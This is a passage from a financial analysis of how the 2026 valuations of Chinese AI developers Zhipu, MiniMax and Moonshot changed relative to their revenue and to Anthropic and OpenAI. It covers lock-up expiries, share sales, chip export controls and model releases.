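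A company with a higher valuation can raise more money by selling the same percentage of itself. Anthropic's February round raised $30 billion for about 8% of the company. Selling the same percentage of Moonshot at $18 billion would have raised about $1.4 billion. Better-funded companies can build more data centres, train better models and win more customers, which supports a higher valuation.

American export controls on advanced chips are another problem for the Chinese companies, one that money alone cannot solve. Zhipu is also on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. Customers abroad can still use Zhipu's models, but the listing may make cautious companies hesitate.

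Zhipu has responded by using Chinese chips. GLM-5.2 runs on processors from Huawei and several other Chinese designers, according to Huxiu, and 晚点LatePost reported in August that Zhipu had started using more than 50,000 additional Chinese chips. This makes the company less dependent on American suppliers and more attractive to Chinese government customers. The number of chips does not show whether they are as cheap to run as Nvidia's.

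Chinese developers had also been able to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need licences for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

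The rule came far too late to affect prices in March, when the older controls were already in force. It is a serious risk for later investors. A company that releases a new model every three months, as Moonshot nearly did in 2026, can stay close to the American leaders. If it released one only once a year, it would probably be well behind them most of the time.

### Where the comparison stood in early December 2026

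Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share, while OpenAI is still private. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale at the same price, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The shares reached $114.99 that day before falling to around $95 in the afternoon, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

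Reports of Anthropic's value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different numbers of shares. On 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave a market value of $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The same day, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave nearly $2.2 trillion at $122.14, which implies about 18 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reported a "fully diluted" valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which matches the second count. Fully diluted valuations include shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Private valuations normally include them too, so the higher figure is better for comparison with December 2025.

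OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but has postponed the listing until the first half of 2027. In November, unnamed sources said it had received $11 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had originally wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion and lowered its target because investors showed less interest than it expected.

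The table uses the latest valuations that can be matched with a sales figure. MiniMax's valuation is the HK$268 price of the new shares it sold in July, multiplied by its total number of shares after that sale.

| Company | Valuation | ARR | Value divided by ARR | Value compared with December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $2.15 trillion (3 December) | $80 billion (October) | 27 | 12 times |
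| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (November) | $50 billion (September) | 25 | 2.5 times |
| Zhipu | $66 billion (early September) | $1.6 billion (August) | 41 | 10 times |
| Moonshot | about $50 billion (October) | about $1 billion (August) | 50 | 12 times |
| MiniMax | about $12 billion (July) | over $800 million (August) | up to 15 | 1.8 times |

The Chinese companies' valuations therefore rose faster only during the winter. Anthropic's valuation has since grown about as much from its December 2025 level as Moonshot's and Zhipu's had by the autumn, though all three figures include money raised in the meantime. The gap in multiples has also shrunk. Zhipu's valuation per dollar of ARR was eight times Anthropic's in March, but only about twice as high based on Anthropic's offer price of roughly 19 times ARR.

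MiniMax went from the most expensive of the five to the cheapest. Its figure is the least reliable in the table, because it combines a July price with August sales and companies usually sell large blocks of new shares at a discount. MiniMax's share price can also change very quickly, and it rose 48% during the morning of 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

Anthropic's share price may not be a very stable benchmark either. The company sold only about 5% of its fully diluted shares to the public, roughly the same proportion as MiniMax's free float in January. Investors also disagree widely about its value. In October, the research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its valuation at the offer price a month later.

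## Did the valuations hold after March 2026?

Of the three companies, only Moonshot was worth more in late 2026 than in March. MiniMax was worth about $7 billion by 4 December, down from $40 billion on 26 March, and its shares traded below their January offering price. Zhipu's shares more than quadrupled by 22 June, then lost 85% of their peak price by 22 October, which left the company worth less than in March. Moonshot, which had been discussing a valuation of $18 billion in March, was reportedly worth about $50 billion in October. All three companies increased their sales faster than the March prices required, so slow sales cannot explain the falls.

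The table covers the two listed companies. Prices marked "about" come from a market value divided by the number of shares, or from a reported percentage change.

| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | about HK$695 | about HK$990 |
| 8 June | – | HK$508 |
| 18 June | HK$2,094 | about HK$498 |
| 22 June | HK$2,410 | HK$616.50 |
| July, price of new shares | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
| Late August or early September | about HK$1,080 | about HK$312 |
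| 22 October | HK$460.80 | HK$160.70 |
| 25 November | – | HK$87.40 |
| 3 December | – | HK$132.60 |
| 4 December | – | about HK$155 |

### Moonshot's later rounds

Moonshot's May round valued it at $20 billion, including about $2 billion of new money. By 8 June, unnamed sources had told Bloomberg that the company was in talks for another round at $30 billion. Press reports later put that round at $3.5 billion and the pre-money valuation at $31.5 billion, which valued Moonshot at $35 billion in July.

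| Valuation | Latest reported ARR | Value divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|
| $18 billion, March (talks) | over $100 million, early March | up to 180 |
| $20 billion, May | over $200 million, April | up to 100 |
| $35 billion, July | over $300 million, June | up to 117 |
| about $50 billion, October | about $1 billion, August | 50 |

Between March and October, the valuation rose 2.8-fold while annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose about tenfold, so the valuation fell relative to revenue. During the winter, investors had been paying more for each dollar of sales.

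Moonshot's ARR grew from $300 million (about $25 million a month) to $1 billion (about $83 million a month). Most of that growth came after it released Kimi K3 in July, even though it had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time. But the $1 billion figure, for August, is Sacra's estimate, and yearly subscriptions paid in advance may have inflated it.

Anyone who invested at a valuation of $18 billion did well on paper. The share price rose about 58% between the May round, which had a post-money valuation of $20 billion, and the July round, which had a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion. If the $50 billion valuation in October included no cash raised after the July round, $100 invested in May had become worth about $225.

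Those investors still had no easy way to sell. In September, Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. A confidential filing lets the exchange examine a company's accounts before the public sees them. China Money Network reported that Moonshot hoped to raise $3 billion, or about 6% of the company at a valuation of $50 billion.

To prepare for the listing, Moonshot had been replacing its offshore ownership structure with a mainland Chinese one since at least June. This may satisfy regulators in Beijing, but it would also subject Moonshot's existing investors to the Chinese law that stops Zhipu's early backers from selling for a year after a listing. If Moonshot sells only 6% of its shares and cornerstone investors take half of those, about 3% of the company will be tradable at first, even less than Zhipu had in January.

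### Zhipu at HK$1 trillion

Zhipu's largest gains came in five trading days beginning on Monday 15 June, two days after Anthropic cut off foreign access to its best models and Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to everyone. 每日经济新闻 reported that Zhipu's shares rose more than 32% that day and MiniMax's more than 7%. Zhipu released the model's weights on 17 June. The next day its shares rose 26% to close at HK$2,094, even though the Hang Seng Tech Index fell below 4,600 during the session, according to 中金在线's *智谱飙升超26%收于2094港元创历史新高，市值突破9300亿港元* (2026).

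Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42% on 22 June, to HK$2,980, Feng reported that morning. They closed 19% below that peak, at HK$2,410, which valued the company at HK$1.07 trillion ($137 billion).

National Business Daily reported that GLM-5.2 came within about one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a test of programming projects that take hours, and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Zhipu would need far more than one good model to justify its price. On the earlier assumptions of a 15% yearly return and a final value of 10 times sales, a valuation of $137 billion would require about $27.6 billion in revenue after five years. JPMorgan, one of Zhipu's most optimistic analysts, had forecast about $14 billion for 2030.

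Even Pan Helin, the economist who attributed the rise largely to scarcity, told National Business Daily that the price must contain some bubble. Tian Feng, who runs a research institute, told the newspaper that Zhipu's shares had gained 84% in a month when only 11.9% of them changed hands. If the 11.9% refers to all of the company's shares, each tradable share was sold about three times on average.

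By early September Zhipu was worth about $66 billion, half its value at the close on 22 June. On 22 October its shares fell 7.1% to HK$460.80, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026), which linked the fall to a price war among model developers. Zhipu was then worth about $29 billion. Its annual recurring revenue had grown from $250 million in March to $1.6 billion in August, so investors were paying about $18 for each dollar of recurring revenue, down from $160 in March.

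### Why did MiniMax fall while Zhipu rose?

MiniMax's shares fell 62% from their March high of HK$1,330 to HK$508 at the close on 8 June. That month, Huxiu attributed the fall to fading enthusiasm for OpenClaw and DeepSeek's price cut for its V4 model. Both should have hurt Zhipu too, yet Zhipu's shares rose. Analysts suggested several differences between the companies that might explain this.

The most popular explanation for the fall in MiniMax's shares was pricing power. MiniMax launched its M3 model on 1 June at about twice the price of its predecessor, M2.7. About a week later it permanently halved the price, returning it to roughly M2.7's level. Zhipu, by contrast, had raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter and kept its customers. The price cut was a bad sign for MiniMax, but it didn't start the fall, because the shares had already dropped 15.7% on the day M3 launched.

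The evidence for Zhipu's pricing power was also weaker than the company's supporters thought. Tian was impressed that API calls had risen 400% while prices rose 83%. Five times as many calls at 1.83 times the price should have brought in about nine times the revenue, but Zhipu's API ARR grew only 3.4-fold over the same months, or 6.4-fold on the highest reading. Either the extra calls were much cheaper than average, or the 400% covers a longer period than the price rise.

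The mix of customers explains less. Huxiu's Zhang Beibei thought that Zhipu's value rested on its installations for Chinese organisations and that larger companies could easily copy MiniMax's consumer apps. But Zhipu's installation business was just as solid in January, when its shares cost HK$116.20, and most of its later growth came from the cloud.

MiniMax's revenue also shifted toward business services, which investors were supposed to like, but its shares kept falling. The API and other business services supplied 63% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from a third in 2025. Huxiu reported in August that much of the new business revenue came from the Token Plan, a cheap subscription with low margins. Investors may therefore have cared more about how much profit customers brought in than about who those customers were.

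Consumer apps carry their own risks. In late November Apple removed a MiniMax chat app because of "pornographic content", according to a headline from 财新网.

Demand from programmers who had lost access to American models fits the dates best. Zhipu's shares jumped 32% on the first trading day after Anthropic's decision. MiniMax's shares gained much less, even though it had far more customers abroad. MiniMax's M3 had been out for only 12 days when Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook it, so programmers looking for the best available substitute had a reason to choose Zhipu. Zhipu's later sales suggest that much of this demand was real, though nobody has published a count of customers who switched from Claude.

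MiniMax and Zhipu also announced plans to list in Shanghai, on 31 May and 1 June respectively. As a mainland company, Zhipu could use a route open to loss-making firms, and it reached the inspection stage of its preparations in 11 days. MiniMax is registered in the Cayman Islands and already listed in Hong Kong, so it needed either a market value of 200 billion yuan or one of 20 billion yuan plus official recognition that its technology was world-leading. Zhang estimated MiniMax's market value at about 150 billion yuan in June and warned that a lower share price could make a Shanghai listing less likely, which would lower the price further.

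Zhipu's easier route to a Shanghai listing probably mattered little. MiniMax's shares fell sharply on the first trading day after it announced its own Shanghai plan, so investors cannot have valued the plan very highly. Zhipu's shares still lost most of their value after June, and the company had no Shanghai shares at the end of November, according to its monthly report on its share count, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026).

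### The July lock-ups

The supply of tradable shares was the clearest difference between the companies. On 8 July Zhipu's cornerstone investors became free to sell 25.7 million shares, which raised the tradable portion from 3.9% to a little under 10%. A day later the lock-ups expired on 46.44% of MiniMax's shares. Huxiu explained that these shares came on top of the roughly 5% already trading, so the float rose to just over half the company, not the 46% that some summaries give.

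The two releases were closer in value. At 22 June prices, the newly tradable shares were worth about HK$62 billion at Zhipu and HK$90 billion at MiniMax. But the likely sellers were different. Nearly half of the Zhipu shares belonged to a fund linked to Beijing's state-owned financial holding company, which might be slow to sell for political or strategic reasons. Many of the MiniMax shares belonged to financial investors who had bought before the listing and still had large profits.

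MiniMax's shares fell further than Zhipu's around the lock-up expiries, as expected if small floats had inflated both prices. In July Zhipu arranged to sell new shares at HK$1,588, when its market price was about HK$1,825, down 24% from 22 June. MiniMax sold new shares at HK$268. If that price included the same 13% discount as Zhipu's, MiniMax's market price was about HK$308, half its 22 June level. Hong Kong generally bars companies from issuing more shares in the six months after listing, so both sales must have followed the lock-up expiries.

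MiniMax lost twice as much in a few weeks as the Hang Seng Tech Index lost in almost six months, so a general fall in technology shares cannot account for its decline. The index closed at 3,469 on 4 December, according to 金融界's *港股收评* (2026), about a quarter below its level of around 4,600 on 18 June.

Much of MiniMax's fall came before the expiry. Tian considered this rational, because investors who knew that ten times as many shares would soon be tradable had no reason to wait until then to sell. Shen Meng of the investment firm Chanson Capital suggested that foreign holders were more likely than state investors to sell, to buy shares in the large American listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such sales could have added to the pressure on the share price, but he offered no trading data.

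Zhipu's share price fell about 75% between its July share sale and 22 October, while MiniMax's fell by a little under half over roughly the same period. From the close on 22 June to 22 October, Zhipu lost 81% and MiniMax lost 74%. The lock-up expiry helps explain why MiniMax fell first, but keeping more than 90% of Zhipu's shares off the market before the July sale did not prevent its later fall.

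New buyers from mainland China did not stop MiniMax's share price from falling either. Huxiu had expected the company to join Stock Connect in August, which would let mainland investors buy its shares. In the three trading days to 18 November, they bought HK$596 million more of its shares than they sold, but the price fell 20.5%, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*.

### Raising money at lower prices

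MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion ($2.1 billion) in July. It sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, which raised about HK$9.5 billion. Most of the rest came from convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price.

Because its share price had fallen, MiniMax had to issue more shares to raise this money. The new shares increased its total by 11%. At the March high of HK$1,330, an increase of only 2.3% would have raised the same HK$9.5 billion. Even so, MiniMax was right not to wait, because by 22 October its shares were 40% below the July price.

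Zhipu planned to raise about HK$31 billion from its July share sale, almost twice MiniMax's total, while increasing its number of shares by little more than 4%. The high June price gave Zhipu money for chips and research that MiniMax could have raised only by selling a much larger stake. Buyers who paid HK$1,588 a share had lost 71% by 22 October.

Zhipu also borrowed 20.14 billion yuan ($2.9 billion), more than six times its adjusted loss for 2025, through convertible bonds due in 2027. The lenders can exchange the bonds for shares at HK$892.50 each. On 22 October the shares traded at about half that price, so lenders who converted would have lost about half their money. Unless the share price nearly doubles from that level, Zhipu will probably have to repay the bonds in cash or borrow again.

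### Did the sales justify the March prices?

MiniMax's revenue rose 283% from a year earlier to $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That was 48% more than its revenue for all of 2025. Revenue from business services grew eightfold to $73.9 million, and revenue from consumer apps doubled to $42.6 million.

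Huxiu reported that MiniMax's second-quarter revenue was 82% higher than its first-quarter revenue, which implies about $41 million in the first quarter and $75 million in the second. In March, MiniMax had announced an ARR of over $150 million. An ARR of $150 million is $37.5 million a quarter, which is less than the first-quarter revenue, so the announced rate was not exaggerated.

The August ARR of over $800 million deserves more caution because MiniMax calculated it from one week's sales rather than a month's. It implies sales of about $15 million that week, compared with a weekly average of under $6 million in the second quarter. Sales were clearly rising fast, but a promotion or new product that week could have made the annual figure much too high.

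On the earlier assumptions, the next table shows how far each company had come by August towards justifying its March price.

| Company | March price | Revenue needed after five years | Yearly growth needed, from March | ARR in August | Yearly growth still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $40 billion | $8.0 billion | 100% | $1.6 billion | about 42% |
| MiniMax | $40 billion | $8.0 billion | 120% | over $800 million | about 65% |
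| Moonshot | $18 billion | $3.6 billion | 105% | about $1 billion | about 32% |

All three companies were well ahead of schedule. MiniMax needed about $200 million of revenue in 2026, the first year of the revenue path that starts from its 2025 accounts. It would pass $260 million even if quarterly revenue stayed at its second-quarter level for the rest of the year.

MiniMax's adjusted loss for the half-year was $293.0 million, more than in all of 2025. It spent $296.9 million on research and development, and its gross profit of $20.8 million covered 7% of that.

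MiniMax stated that its gross margin rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Huxiu reported a fall from 33.5%, a figure that matches the second half of 2025. The fall is more worrying for investors, because MiniMax kept about half as much of each dollar of sales as it had a few months before, just as it began to sell far more.

At a gross margin of 17.9%, revenue of $8 billion would produce a gross profit of about $1.4 billion. MiniMax was already spending on research at an annual rate of almost $600 million, more than double the rate a year earlier. Investors who had assumed in March that the company would one day be worth 10 times its sales had good reason to lower that multiple.

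Competition then made higher margins less likely. 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) described cheap new models from Chinese rivals and large price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. On 19 October, MiniMax released its first new text model in more than four months, again at a low price, and investors were unimpressed. Three days later its shares closed below the offer price for the first time. 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) also blamed a large global fall in technology shares.

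MiniMax had one big success that summer. Users downloaded its open-weight video model, H3, more than 24 million times in three weeks, according to Huxiu. But the downloads were free, and ByteDance had a strong competing product.

### MiniMax's jump in December

MiniMax's shares reached their lowest close, HK$87.40, on 25 November, 93% below the March high. The company was then worth about $4 billion, compared with $6.5 billion when it listed. Investors worried about both its losses and its supply of computing power, and the new American limits on renting advanced chips had taken effect six days earlier.

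The shares then rose 77% in seven trading days. 刘 (2026) reports in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* that they gained more than 19% on 3 December and closed at HK$132.60, which valued MiniMax at HK$46.7 billion. Social media posts had started speculation about a new model that afternoon, according to headlines in 信報財經新聞. MiniMax released the model, M4, that evening.

On 4 December the shares rose by as much as 48% before closing about 17% higher, near HK$155. That made MiniMax worth about HK$55 billion, or $7 billion. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell on both days, by 0.64% and 1.38%, so M4 almost certainly caused the jump. Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of MiniMax's shares on 4 December, about a quarter of the company's value, which was possible because most of its shares were now tradable. The price still swung as wildly as it had in February, so such swings evidently do not require a small float.

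M4 addressed two of the investors' worries. The first was the quality of MiniMax's models. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3, and in MiniMax's own tests it was the best Chinese open-weight model on 27 of 30 measures. It was still behind the best foreign models, as 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) noted.

The second worry was chips. MiniMax adapted M4 to run on processors from Huawei and Alibaba. On long tasks a model keeps a record of the text it has read, which can fill a chip's fast memory. M4 needs about a quarter as much memory for this record as its predecessor and can move most of the record to ordinary storage, which suits Chinese chips that have less of this fast memory than Nvidia's. But this helps only with running the model for customers. MiniMax did not train M4 on Chinese chips, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026),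 so American restrictions could still delay its next model.

It is too early to tell whether M4 will improve MiniMax's margins. Foreign customers pay $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens for M4, so the programming job that cost $0.42 with M2.5-Lightning in February would cost about $1.06. M4 uses 66 billion parameters for each token, compared with M2.5's 10 billion. The job's price has risen 2.5-fold, but the basic computing per token has risen 6.6-fold, so MiniMax needs large savings elsewhere to earn more than before. The company also plans to release M4's weights within weeks, after which other companies can offer the model for less.

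### Market values in early December

| Company | 26 March | Latest value | Change in value | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $18 billion (talks) | about $50 billion (October) | +178% | about +125% |
| Zhipu | about $40 billion | about $29 billion (22 October) | −28% | −34% |
| MiniMax | about $40 billion | about $7 billion (4 December) | −82% | −84% |

Zhipu's value may have changed considerably since 22 October. Its shares fell by more than 10% at one point on 16 November and rose by more than 20% on 27 November. They gained over 3% on 3 December (马, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*, 2026) and over 2% the next day (东方财富网, *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*, 2026).

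Moonshot's figure is also hard to compare with the others. In October private investors reportedly valued it at 50 times its August ARR, while the stock market valued Zhipu, which had higher sales, at about 18 times. Kimi K3 may justify some of that difference. But a private valuation can stay the same while share prices fall, because nobody has to trade at it. At Zhipu's October multiple, Moonshot would have been worth about $18 billion, the same as in March. Its planned listing will show whether public investors will pay almost three times that.
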